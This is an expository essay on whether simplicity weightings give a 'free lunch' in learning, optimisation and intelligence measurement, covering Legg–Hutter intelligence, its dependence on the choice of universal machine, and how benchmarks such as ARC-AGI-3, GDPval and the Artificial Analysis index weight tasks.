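Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove two results for learning with two labels, 0 and 1. In the first, a learner sees the labels of all but a fixed number of points. If there are enough points, some learner has an average error below one half under the universal distribution. This learner predicts 1 everywhere when every label it has seen is 1, and can do at least as well as guessing on all other data. As the number of points grows, the function that is 1 everywhere keeps at least a fixed weight, while a function with an exception among the unseen points loses weight because its program has to specify where the exception is. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak", since it guarantees only some advantage over chance.

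Their second result is more useful. It concerns a learner that finds the simplest function consistent with the training data and uses it to label the remaining points. If a random fraction θ of n points is in the training set, the learner's error rate on the rest is at most about

$$\frac{2 \times \text{complexity of the true function}}{n\theta}$$

when n is large, θ is small and the points themselves are easy to describe. With a million points, a tenth of them in the training set, and a function of 500 bits, the limit is about 1%, leaving aside constants that Lattimore and Hutter put at 100 to 500 bits. For a random function, which takes about a million bits to describe, the formula gives a limit above 100% and so guarantees nothing.

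The proof relies on the training points being chosen at random, as if by a long series of coin tosses. Suppose the learner's function agrees with the true one on all the training points but differs on many others. Short programs describe both functions, so a short program can compare them and identify many points that were not chosen. But no short program can provide that much information about a long series of coin tosses, so the two functions cannot differ at many points.

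The guarantee can fail if the training points are not random. Lattimore and Hutter take the 16 strings of four bits and label each with its first bit. If the learner sees only the eight strings that start with 0, the simplest rule is probably that every label is 0, which is wrong for the other eight. Points chosen by coin toss would probably include strings of both kinds.

This second result limits the error for each function separately, rather than averaging over functions, and the limit rises with the function's complexity. Someone who rejects the universal distribution as a set of probabilities can therefore still use it if they expect the true function to be simple.

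### Searching for a maximum

The benefits are less clear in optimisation. Everitt and colleagues prove that the universal distribution gives a free lunch when the search space is large enough. Their proof uses *needle-in-a-haystack functions*, which are 1 at a single point, the needle, and 0 everywhere else. A short program can put the needle at the first point, and its length doesn't depend on the size of the search space. But there are as many possible needles as points, too many for each to have a short program. With 2²⁰ points, or about a million, at least one needle function has a complexity of 19 bits or more. In a large enough search space, two needle functions therefore have different weights. Since they are rearrangements of each other, the weighting is not block uniform, and two optimisers differ on some performance measure. They also prove that optimisers differ in the average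 number of probes they need to find the maximum.

However, this average still grows in proportion to the number of points, whichever optimiser one uses. Needle functions are again the reason, because they are all fairly simple. A program for one needs a fixed number of bits for the general pattern, plus about log₂|X| bits for the position of the needle. Each therefore has a weight of at least some constant c divided by |X|, and together they have a weight of at least c. With equal weights, as for any single optimum, every optimiser needs (|X| + 1)/2 probes on average to find the needle. The overall average is therefore at least

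$$c \times \frac{|X|+1}{2}$$

The constant c may be tiny. If the general pattern takes 20 bits, c is about one in a million. The needle functions then add about half a probe to the average with a million points, 477 probes with a billion, and 477,000 with a trillion. Even if an optimiser found the maximum within ten probes on all the other functions, its average would eventually grow in proportion to the number of points.

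Everitt and colleagues prove a similar limit for any computable optimiser by constructing a function on which it does as badly as possible. A program can simulate the optimiser on every function and print one whose maximum the optimiser finds only on its last probe. This program has to contain the optimiser, but it doesn't get longer as the search space grows, so the bad function always keeps some weight. If the optimiser's program is 100 bits long, that weight is of the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Even in a search space of 10²⁴ points, the function would add only about a millionth of a probe to the average.

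Optimisers can still differ greatly within these limits, because the constants can differ. The limits also matter only for measures whose worst value grows with the search space, such as the number of probes. Still, they show that a simple function can be hard to search. For example, a learner that always predicts 0 makes at most one mistake on a needle function, but an optimiser has to find the exceptional point.

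### Testing agents on random programs

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the Legg–Hutter measure into a practical test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. The test generates random programs, runs the agent in the environment each one describes, and averages the rewards without weighting them. Short programs come up more often, so the average already favours them, and there is no need to calculate any environment's complexity.

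Legg and Veness wrote the environments in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and added a ninth that produces random values. On each turn, the program reads the agent's recent actions and returns an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. They discarded programs that needed more than 1,000 computing steps to respond. They also ran each program twice, the second time with the sign of every reward reversed. Any agent that ignores its rewards, such as a random agent, averages zero because it acts the same way in both versions.

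Except for the slowest agent, each test used 10,000 sampled programs. After 100,000 cycles of interaction per program, the agents ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

- Random, which ignores everything it observes.
- Freq, which usually picks the action with the highest average reward so far and ignores its observations.
- Q(0), a standard method that learns the value of each action in each situation.
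- Q(λ), a more general version of Q(0).
- HLQ(λ), a similar method that adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that learns a model of its environment and simulates possible futures.

Legg and Veness had expected this order. In shorter tests, all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI fell relative to the others because it learns slowly. The others kept their order. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations for planning consistently raised its score. A longer history helped up to a length of eight. Beyond that, the gains seemed to stop, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

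The results show that a simplicity weighting can distinguish between real learning algorithms and that agents score higher when they plan more. They are weaker evidence that the score measures intelligence, since Legg and Veness mainly checked whether it agreed with what they already believed about these agents. They also used only one programming language, though the results were similar when they varied details such as the number of symbols.

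### Do a few simple environments decide the score?

*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) shares Hibbard's objection that the universal distribution gives too much weight to the simplest problems. Hibbard adds that lucky early actions in simple environments may then count for more than good decisions in difficult ones.

Suppose an environment of complexity 10 bits gives a reward of 1 if the agent's first action is left, and another of complexity 11 bits gives a reward of 1 if it is right. An agent cannot know beforehand which first action is better, but one that starts with left gains 1/2,048 over one that starts with right. To make up for this, the second agent would have to score 1 against the first agent's 0 in 512 environments of complexity 20 bits.

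Legg and Veness's reversed rewards remove this kind of luck, because an action rewarded in one version is penalized by the same amount in the other. An environment in which all agents do equally well doesn't affect their ranking, however much weight it has. Very simple environments can therefore take up much of the total weight without determining which agent scores higher.

Legg and Veness also checked how many of the programs in their test were short. In a sample of 200,000, almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had at least 20. They found programs with fewer than five symbols not very interesting and many with about 30 incomprehensible. The share of long programs is only partly reassuring, because a long program may describe an environment that a much shorter one could also produce.

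Another remedy is Hibbard's minimum and maximum size for environments. The minimum excludes trivial cases, and the maximum allows complex environments to have more weight than simple ones. Someone then has to choose both limits and the weights of the environments between them.

### Are short programs just easy questions?

Hibbard also argues that Occam's razor applies to answers, whereas the programs in an intelligence measure are questions. Shorter answers are preferable, but a longer program poses a harder question and so arguably deserves more weight. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* makes the related objection that environments should be chosen by an actual measure of difficulty instead of the universal distribution.

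The C-Test, by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, grades questions by complexity. One question with a complexity of 12 asks for the next letter in a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The answer is g, because the letters alternate between two series, one moving back one letter at a time and the other moving forward two. Legg and Hutter report that tests on people gave reasonable results, but they object that the C-Test involves only passive prediction, with no environment for the agent to affect.

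They weight environments by simplicity rather than difficulty because an agent applies Occam's razor to models of its environment. Rewarding this on average requires weights that follow the complexity of the environment, which is different from the complexity of good strategies. As in search, a short program can still be hard. For example, a short program can multiply two large random primes and reward the agent only for finding them again, but nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer.

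Hibbard accepts that coin tosses produce short programs more often than long ones. Much of the disagreement is about what the weights are for. Short programs should get more weight if the weights represent the chance of meeting an environment that a random program generated. But a test meant to separate very capable agents needs many environments in which some of them fail.

### Computability and running time

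Nobody can calculate the Legg–Hutter score exactly, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Finding an object's shortest description requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of these never stop running, and no general method can identify which. Legg and Hutter argue that a definition need not be a practical test. They compare their definition of intelligence to the definition of a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, but defining randomness as passing a fixed list of tests would be worse, because someone could design a regular sequence that passed them all.

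Random sampling avoids the need to calculate complexity, but some programs may still never stop. A time limit solves this problem, but it gives slow environments no weight.

Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program takes to run, so a short program counts as simple even if it needs billions of years to produce each response. Legg and Hutter suggest two replacements that count running time as well as length. One is the computer scientist Leonid Levin's Kt, which adds the base-two logarithm of the running time to the program's length. A 20-bit program that runs for 2⁴⁰ steps has a total of 60, while a 30-bit program that runs for 2¹⁰ steps has a total of 40, so the longer program counts as simpler. Kt is computable because a search that has found a program with a total of 40 can ignore every program longer than 40 bits and stop every other program after 2⁴⁰ steps.

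The other replacement is the *speed prior*, a weighting that favours objects that are quick to compute as well as those with short programs. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 2002. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber suggest using it to reformulate the Legg–Hutter measure.

Such calculations can still be too slow in practice. Legg and Veness note that finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program for the C-Test, which uses Kt, required running more than two trillion programs. Their own limit of 1,000 steps is a cruder way to favour fast environments. Raising the limit had no measurable effect on the scores.

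## Does a simplicity weighting depend on the choice of programming language?

The *invariance theorem*, which goes back to Solomonoff and Kolmogorov in the 1960s, limits how much a change of programming language can alter an object's Kolmogorov complexity. Take two universal machines U and V. Since U can run any program, some string of bits, an interpreter, makes U behave like V from then on. Putting this interpreter in front of V's shortest program for an object x gives a program for x on U. Therefore

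$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

where c is the interpreter's length, which is the same for every x. The argument also works in the other direction, so the two complexities never differ by more than the longer of the two interpreters.

Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a machine in a non-arbitrary way, but he expected reasonable choices to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. That difference hardly matters for a text as long as *War and Peace*, but it matters far more for a weight, because the complexity is in the exponent. A 100-bit translation between machines can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that if the weights are also rescaled to sum to one, the factor can reach 4 to the power c for a translation of c bits.

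Levin said in 1977 that constants in an exponent should be tens of bits at most, and ideally only a few. The constants for actual languages are larger. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) makes a rough comparison with the Pascal interpreters of early home computers, which suggests constants of 10,000 to 100,000 bits. The computer scientist John Tromp designed a very compact language whose universal program takes only 425 bits, which is still far above Levin's limit.

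The theorem therefore does little to guarantee that a ranking stays the same when the language changes. Suppose agent A leads agent B overall. Changing the language could divide the weight of every environment where A does better by 2ᶜ and multiply the weight of every environment where B does better by 2ᶜ. The theorem alone guarantees that A stays ahead only if A's total weighted gains over B, under the original language, are more than 4ᶜ times B's total weighted gains over A. For a 10-bit translation, that factor is about a million.

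### Why prediction can tolerate a poor choice

A predictor can recover from a poor initial weighting by updating its weights as data arrive. Suppose one rule correctly predicts every digit of a binary sequence, a rival rule treats each digit as a coin toss, and the choice of language initially gives the rival 2¹⁰⁰ times as much weight as the correct rule. Each new digit halves that ratio, because the correct rule gave the digit a probability of 1 and the rival gave it one half. After 100 digits the two rules have equal weight, and after 110 the correct rule has about a thousand times as much as the rival.

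In general, if a predictor averages over many rules and one of them starts with weight w, the predictor's total loss exceeds that rule's by at most log₂(1/w). The loss on each digit is the logarithm of one over the probability given to it. Sterkenburg (2026) proves this bound in *Solomonoff induction* by noting that the average always includes w times the rule's own probability. A 100-bit translation therefore adds at most 100 bits to the bound, even for a sequence of a billion digits.

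This reassurance applies to long sequences. Sterkenburg points out that if we fix the sequence first and then choose the two machines, its complexity on one can differ from its complexity on the other by any amount. Two universal predictors need not even converge to the same predictions on every sequence.

Data correct the predictor, but nothing similar corrects the weights in an intelligence score. Although the agent may learn within each environment, the environment's weight is determined by the choice of programming language and does not change however long the test runs.

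AIXI falls between these cases, because it updates its weights but also chooses what it will observe. It always takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all computable environments, though no program can compute its behaviour exactly. The weights start from the universal distribution and shift towards environments that fit the history so far. AIXI is guaranteed the highest possible Legg–Hutter score only if the agent and the score use the same machine.

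AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, but not necessarily those of actions it never takes. If its initial weights make a safe action look disastrous, AIXI may never try the action and so never find out that it is safe. Leike and Hutter show that for this reason no invariance theorem like the one for prediction can hold for AIXI.

### Machines that rig the score

Hibbard proved in 2008 that for any environment, there is a universal machine that gives it a weight of 1/2 and gives all other environments combined almost none. On one such machine, the one-digit program 1 runs the chosen environment. A program that starts with ten 0s runs its remaining digits as a program on an ordinary universal machine, and every other program runs forever without producing anything. All the other environments share a weight of at most 1/1,024, so an agent's score is half its performance in the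 chosen environment, plus less than 0.001.

If the chosen environment is a game of chess, Deep Blue comes close to the highest possible score. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that this sensitivity to the language could be useful, since a tester could measure chess intelligence by choosing a machine on which chess is easy to program. But because changing the language can turn the measure into a chess test, it doesn't measure general intelligence until someone specifies which language to use.

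Researchers in this field usually avoid the problem by relying only on theorems that hold for every universal machine, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes. No ranking of agents holds for every machine. If A scores higher than B on one machine, B still does better in some computable environment, because no agent dominates another across all of them. Hibbard's construction can put B ahead by giving that environment half the weight and making the other weights too small to change the result.

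Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior*, an initial weighting of environments, gives every agent the same intelligence score. Suppose agents have two actions and a lifetime of m steps, after which rewards no longer count. The machine that defines this prior reads m extra bits, one for each step, before each ordinary program. If a step's bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's two actions before passing the agent's choice to the program. Each ordinary program therefore has 2ᵐ scrambled versions of equal length.

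For example, if a program has a lifetime of two steps and always gives a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right, its four scrambled versions have equal weight.

| Action that pays at each step | Stay after a win, switch after a loss | Always left | Switch after a win, stay after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Left, right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right, left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
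| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The learner that stays after a win did best when payoffs were fixed, but the scrambled versions cancel its advantage. The same cancellation happens for every program, so under this weighting no action affects expected rewards and all learners tie, as in the No Free Lunch theorems. This is still nominally a simplicity weighting because it favours short programs. A 20-bit program becomes four 22-bit ones, and a 30-bit program becomes four 32-bit ones.

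Hibbard wanted a machine on which all agents score almost the same, but noted that the original measure counts each environment once, however many programs produce it. Leike and Hutter count every program instead. Agents score almost the same on their machine, but only if they live no longer than the m steps for which it was built.

Leike and Hutter's *dogmatic prior* makes AIXI follow any computable policy, however poor, as long as AIXI expects some reward from following it. The prior gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. If this environment has 99% of the weight, deviating has an expected value of at most about 0.01, so AIXI follows the policy whenever it expects more than that from doing so. While it follows the policy, its observations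 are the same whether or not deviating would really end all reward, so it never gets evidence that deviating is safe.

If the policy predicts only every third digit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will do the same, which is worse than the half it would get right by tossing a coin. An AIXI that maximizes only its next reward avoids this particular problem, because a threat to later rewards doesn't affect it.

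An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can have a Legg–Hutter score close to the minimum when an ordinary machine sets the weights. Conversely, any computable policy, including one that does nothing, can score close to the maximum on some machine. This is because AIXI has the top score on the machine that defines its prior, and the dogmatic prior makes it behave almost exactly like the chosen policy.

Third, an ordinary AIXI can score close to the minimum if somebody changes the machine used to define the score. For example, the new machine could run the same environment for every program, except those that start with ten 0s, where it runs the rest of the program as usual. In that environment, AIXI's usual first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 1/1,024, while any agent that starts differently scores at least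 1,023/1,024. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective and that AIXI is optimal only relative to a machine.

### What would make a language natural?

Leike and Hutter themselves call these machines unnatural, and nobody would choose them for ordinary programming. If there is a principled way to exclude them, "entirely subjective" is too strong. Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, looked for such a way by comparing how easily machines imitate each other. He describes a bad machine that prints a fixed string of a million random bits when given the program 0, and runs an ordinary machine when the program starts with 1. The bad machine needs one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs about a million to imitate the bad one.

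One could therefore require short translations in both directions. This excludes Müller's bad machine, but not all the others. With the 1% threshold used above, a dogmatic machine needs about 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs. The translation in the other direction has to describe the threshold and the policy, and needs a fixed number of bits for the ordinary machine. A policy of repeating one action forever has a very short description. The indifference prior for a lifetime of 100 steps needs 100 bits in one direction and little more than a description of the number 100 in the other. A limit of several hundred bits, which Kolmogorov thought realistic for reasonable languages, could admit both the dogmatic machine and the indifference prior. As Leike and Hutter point out, the requirement also needs an ordinary machine to measure from, which somebody still has to choose.

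A language designer can deliberately make translations short. Bauwens and colleagues build a language that reserves a 10-bit code for each of a hundred chosen operations, while every program from the original language becomes only 10 bits longer. They suggest this to shrink the constants in mathematical proofs, but Hibbard's machine uses the same kind of shortcut for a single environment. A program may therefore be short only because the designer had its result in mind.

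Müller proposed weighting universal machines by a random walk among them. At each step, the current machine is fed one random bit, and what it would do with the rest of its input defines another machine. The walk moves to that machine if it is universal, and otherwise uses the other bit. If the share of time the walk spent at each machine converged, that share would be a natural weight for the machine. The walk should rarely visit the bad machine, because it is easy to leave and hard to reach.

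Unfortunately, the walk doesn't settle down. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal machines in which the first reads one bit, the second two bits, the third three, and so on. Each returns to an ordinary machine only if all the bits it reads are 0, and otherwise moves on to the next. The chance of never returning is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{7}{8} \times \tfrac{15}{16} \times \cdots \approx 0.29$$

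Since the walk can drift away forever, no long-run shares exist.

He also gives a deeper reason, which involves renaming all the outputs. For example, one person might record a gas by listing its particles' positions first, and another by listing their velocities first. Renaming turns each machine into a different one but leaves the pattern of imitation between machines unchanged. Any weights based only on that pattern must give a string and its renamed versions the same probability, which must be zero because there are infinitely many versions. Some smaller sets of machines do have stable weights, but renaming the outputs produces another set that could equally be called the natural one.

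Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the choice of machine must fail. His argument is convincing for attempts that use only relations between machines. Someone could still prefer one encoding based on a judgement about the world, such as one drawn from what they know about gases.

Averaging over all machines doesn't avoid the choice either, because the average needs weights for the machines. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves that if such an average gives every universal machine some weight and can be approximated from below by a program, it is the universal distribution of a single universal machine. Every universal distribution can also be written as such an average, so averaging leaves the set of possible weightings unchanged.

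### Symmetry as a requirement

Alexander and Hutter propose a more modest requirement, that the machine be symmetric. A machine is symmetric if every environment has the same complexity as the version with its rewards reversed, as they are in Legg and Veness's test. On such a machine, an agent that ignores rewards scores exactly 0, as it does on average in Legg and Veness's test. If an agent is changed to treat rewards as punishments and punishments as rewards, its score changes sign.

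The symmetry requirement excludes machines that give most of their weight to an environment that rewards every agent. With a suitable encoding of environments, any universal machine can easily be made symmetric by requiring each program to start with a bit that determines whether the rewards are reversed. Because this works for any universal machine, the requirement still leaves a huge choice of machines.

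Suppose an environment first gives a reward of 0.01, then 0.99 for going left or −0.99 for going right. Its mirror image first gives −0.01, then −0.99 for left or 0.99 for right. An agent that goes left after a positive reward and right after a negative one earns a total of 1 in the first environment and 0.98 in the second, while an agent that does the opposite earns −0.98 and −1. A symmetric machine can give these two environments nearly all the weight, and an agent's score then depends almost entirely on its arbitrary habit of going left or right after each kind of first reward.

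Alexander and Hutter also describe machines on which renaming the actions leaves complexity unchanged. This removes the bias in the example, because versions of an environment with left and right exchanged get equal weight and the two agents tie. Agents can still learn if each action keeps its new name throughout. If the names can change separately at every step, the result is the indifference prior, under which no agent can do better than another. So a tester who keeps adding symmetries to make the language fairer will eventually remove the differences the test is meant to measure.

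### Agreeing on a language

These requirements can exclude some languages as unreasonable, but none selects a single language. People might still agree on one by convention. Ebtekar and colleagues propose a minimal machine as a "Schelling point", a choice people can converge on because it stands out, with each person's background knowledge supplied separately. They argue that the machine's exact design matters little if it keeps the constants in their theorems small. That is reasonable for their theorems about prediction, but a difference of even a few bits can change a close ranking of agents. Earlier attempts also give little reason to expect agreement. Bauwens and colleagues report that others seem never to have made essential use of the specific languages proposed by Levin and by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin.

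*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) takes the opposite approach and builds human culture into the reference machine. Its new version of the C-Test uses a language model as the machine and ordinary prompts as programs. A prompt's length in bits depends on the probability the model assigns to its words, so familiar phrases take few bits. One question might list Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro. The prompt "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" describes the pattern briefly, whereas a program for a bare Turing machine would have to encode the geography.

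He used this measure, with an allowance for running time, to grade the difficulty of questions, which he then gave to twelve language models. Questions graded as harder had lower success rates, with a rank correlation of −0.79. This is good evidence that the chosen language predicts what current models find difficult, but weaker evidence that the language is natural in any wider sense, because the models tested also learned from human text. Bauwens and colleagues, who had suggested that language models might supply such probabilities, noted that people would still have to agree on which model and training data to use.

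Sterkenburg says that arguments for a "most natural" machine look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases. Hernández-Orallo's choice is an example, since it counts a pattern as simple if people often talk about it. A tester can defend that preference only by appealing to the purpose of the test or to facts about the world, because all universal machines are equivalent in the theory of computation.

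## What if environments are weighted by what matters to people?

The purpose of a test can determine the weights directly. Someone who wants to know how useful a system is, or how closely it matches human abilities, can include only the tasks people care about. Any such list breaks the symmetry behind the No Free Lunch theorems. For example, it might include adding up an invoice but not the many variants of that task in which wrong answers earn the reward.

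### Weighting goals separately

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a general formula for this in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). He wanted a measure closer to the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialised for particular goals and surroundings. In the Legg–Hutter measure, an environment's rewards define the goal. Goertzel weights goals separately, so the same kitchen can count once for cooking and again for cleaning up. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, gives an agent's "pragmatic general intelligence" as

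$$\Pi(\pi)=\sum_{\mu,g,T}\nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$$

Here ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment. V is agent π's expected total reward when pursuing the goal over a time interval T. The factor τ is 1 if the interval is a sensible length for judging that goal and 0 otherwise. For example, τ is 0 if the goal is to write a novel and the interval is ten minutes.

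Suppose the only environment is a kitchen. Agent A scores 0.9 at cooking and 0.2 at cleaning up, while agent B scores 0.4 and 0.9. If cooking has a weight of 0.7 and cleaning 0.3, A leads by 0.69 to 0.55. With equal weights, B leads by 0.65 to 0.55. People who agree on a realistic set of environments may therefore still disagree about which agent is more intelligent.

A second version of the formula divides each reward by the computing resources the agent used, so it counts efficiency, as Yudkowsky wanted. An agent that earns 0.9 with three units of computing scores 0.3, while one that earns 0.5 with one unit scores 0.5. But a trivial program that earns 0.01 with a hundredth of a unit scores 1, so this version can favour agents that achieve almost nothing if they use very little computing.

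Goertzel measures breadth separately, by how evenly an agent's success is spread across contexts. With eight equally weighted contexts, an agent that performs equally in all of them has a breadth of 3 bits, whether it does well or badly, and one that succeeds in only one context has a breadth of 0.

The formula does not specify ν and γ, and equal weights on every possible goal would bring back the tie. In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (2009), Goertzel had looked for suitable weights in the social life of agents with bodies, hoping to avoid being either too mathematically general or too anthropomorphic. Designers of later tests have chosen more concrete weights, often without writing them down.

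### Skills that people can learn

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes and criticises this definition. Chollet's measure gives tasks outside the scope a weight of zero. Within the scope, it accounts for what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it needed and how far it had to generalise. A system that has practised a task a million times therefore gets less credit than one that learns it in ten tries.

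Chollet's definition led to the ARC-AGI series of tests. The current one, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. But the games, all of which people can solve, use only core knowledge, such as the ideas of objects and number that people acquire without schooling. The test thus gives no weight to most of the skills in the definition, including speaking a language or practising a trade.

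In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defends this by arguing that real-world tasks, like the games, require handling novelty and ambiguity, planning, and adapting. If so, a few games could stand in for a much larger set of tasks. But in *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) found that models with higher scores on earlier ARC tests did not necessarily do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer.

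ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by the number of actions a player takes. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. The run cost about $17,000, whereas ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game attempted, so measuring efficiency in dollars could favour people.

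The score also depends on what counts as part of the agent. When GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, it scored 62.7%. At the same effort setting, it scored 98.6% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests.

By November its successor, GPT-6.2, had reached 100%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. When several models are close to the maximum, reweighting the games cannot separate them by much. ARC Prize had always said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, since the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. It aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, so it designs a new test when models master the old one. Tasks in effect lose their weight once AI can do them, and scores on successive versions are not comparable.

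### The abilities of an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten abilities taken from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which mental test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each ability contributes up to 10% of the total score.

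| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

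GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on each of the ten abilities, so no weighting of them can put GPT-4 ahead. But how far GPT-5 still has to go depends heavily on the weights. Its total would be 100% for someone who cared only about mathematics and 0% for someone who cared only about storing new memories. Dropping memory storage and weighting the other nine abilities equally would raise its total from 57% to 63%.

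Hendrycks and colleagues count only a score of 100% as AGI, so whether a system qualifies depends on which abilities are on the list, not on their exact weights. As long as every ability has some weight, a total of 100% requires full marks on all ten. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that this list excludes six physical or sensory abilities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability, so a system with a perfect mind and no body would score 50%.

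The weights within each ability are just as open to question. Planning contributes up to 1% to the total score, the same as drawing circles quickly with a mouse. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores because a system could score 90% overall even if it can't remember anything new.

### Work that people pay for

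OpenAI's *GDPval* uses economic data to choose tasks. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Among the occupations in each sector that people do mainly on computers, they picked those with the highest total wages, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks per occupation, based on their own work. For five of the tasks in each occupation, other experts compared the models' work with a professional's without being told which was which.

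Since every occupation has the same number of tasks, each accounts for 1/44 of the score, or about 2.3%. GDP and wages determine which occupations are included, but not how much each one counts. A sector with 4.9% of GDP would be excluded, while one with 5.1% would count about as much as a sector twice its size. Tasks in the subset also count equally, although they are worth between $13 and $4,114. Weighting them by value would probably lower the models' scores, because a task's value is the time it requires multiplied by the hourly wage, and models did worse on longer tasks.

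In the 2025 results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with 47.6% of its work rated at least as good as the professional's. Claude did better than GPT-5 on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides but worse on plain text, so the mix of file types affected the ranking. The score also counts a narrow loss the same as a catastrophic one. Experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

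Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version, GDPval-AA. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how an AI judge compares two models' work on the same task, and how the results become Elo ratings like those used in chess. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857, Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 1,838. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points either way, so the order of the first three could easily be due to chance. The ratings compare models with each other, not with human professionals.

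Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) think GDP is the wrong guide. In *GDPx*, they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come mostly from fields that profit from the most advanced models. Their test covers eleven such fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and law, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model in their first results scored only 12%.

### Two leading models in opposite orders

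In September 2026, the ranking of two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, depended on the test. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 61 points and Claude Fable 5.1 66 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of practical work, coding, science and knowledge. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of visual puzzles, ARC Prize lists 95% for GPT-6 and 90% for Claude Fable 5.1. Both gaps are five points, so the two models tie if the tests have equal weight.

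| Weight of ARC-AGI-2 | Weight of Intelligence Index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95 | 90 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 86.5 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 78 | 78 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 69.5 | 72 |
| 0 | 1 | 61 | 66 |

A point on one test may not mean as much as a point on the other, but rescaling either test would only change the weights again.

The ranking also reverses for their successors. GPT-6.2 leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 95.8% to 93.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and by 100% to 97.7% on ARC-AGI-3. But Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 first on that index and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

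The index's weights help explain this. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index in October, it gave knowledge work, coding, science and general ability a quarter of the weight each. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra on difficult physics problems, factual recall, and an exam that mixes knowledge with reasoning, which together carry 30% of the weight. Astra leads on scientific research tasks, which carry 15%. The ARC tests give no weight to factual recall, and the index contains no ARC puzzles.

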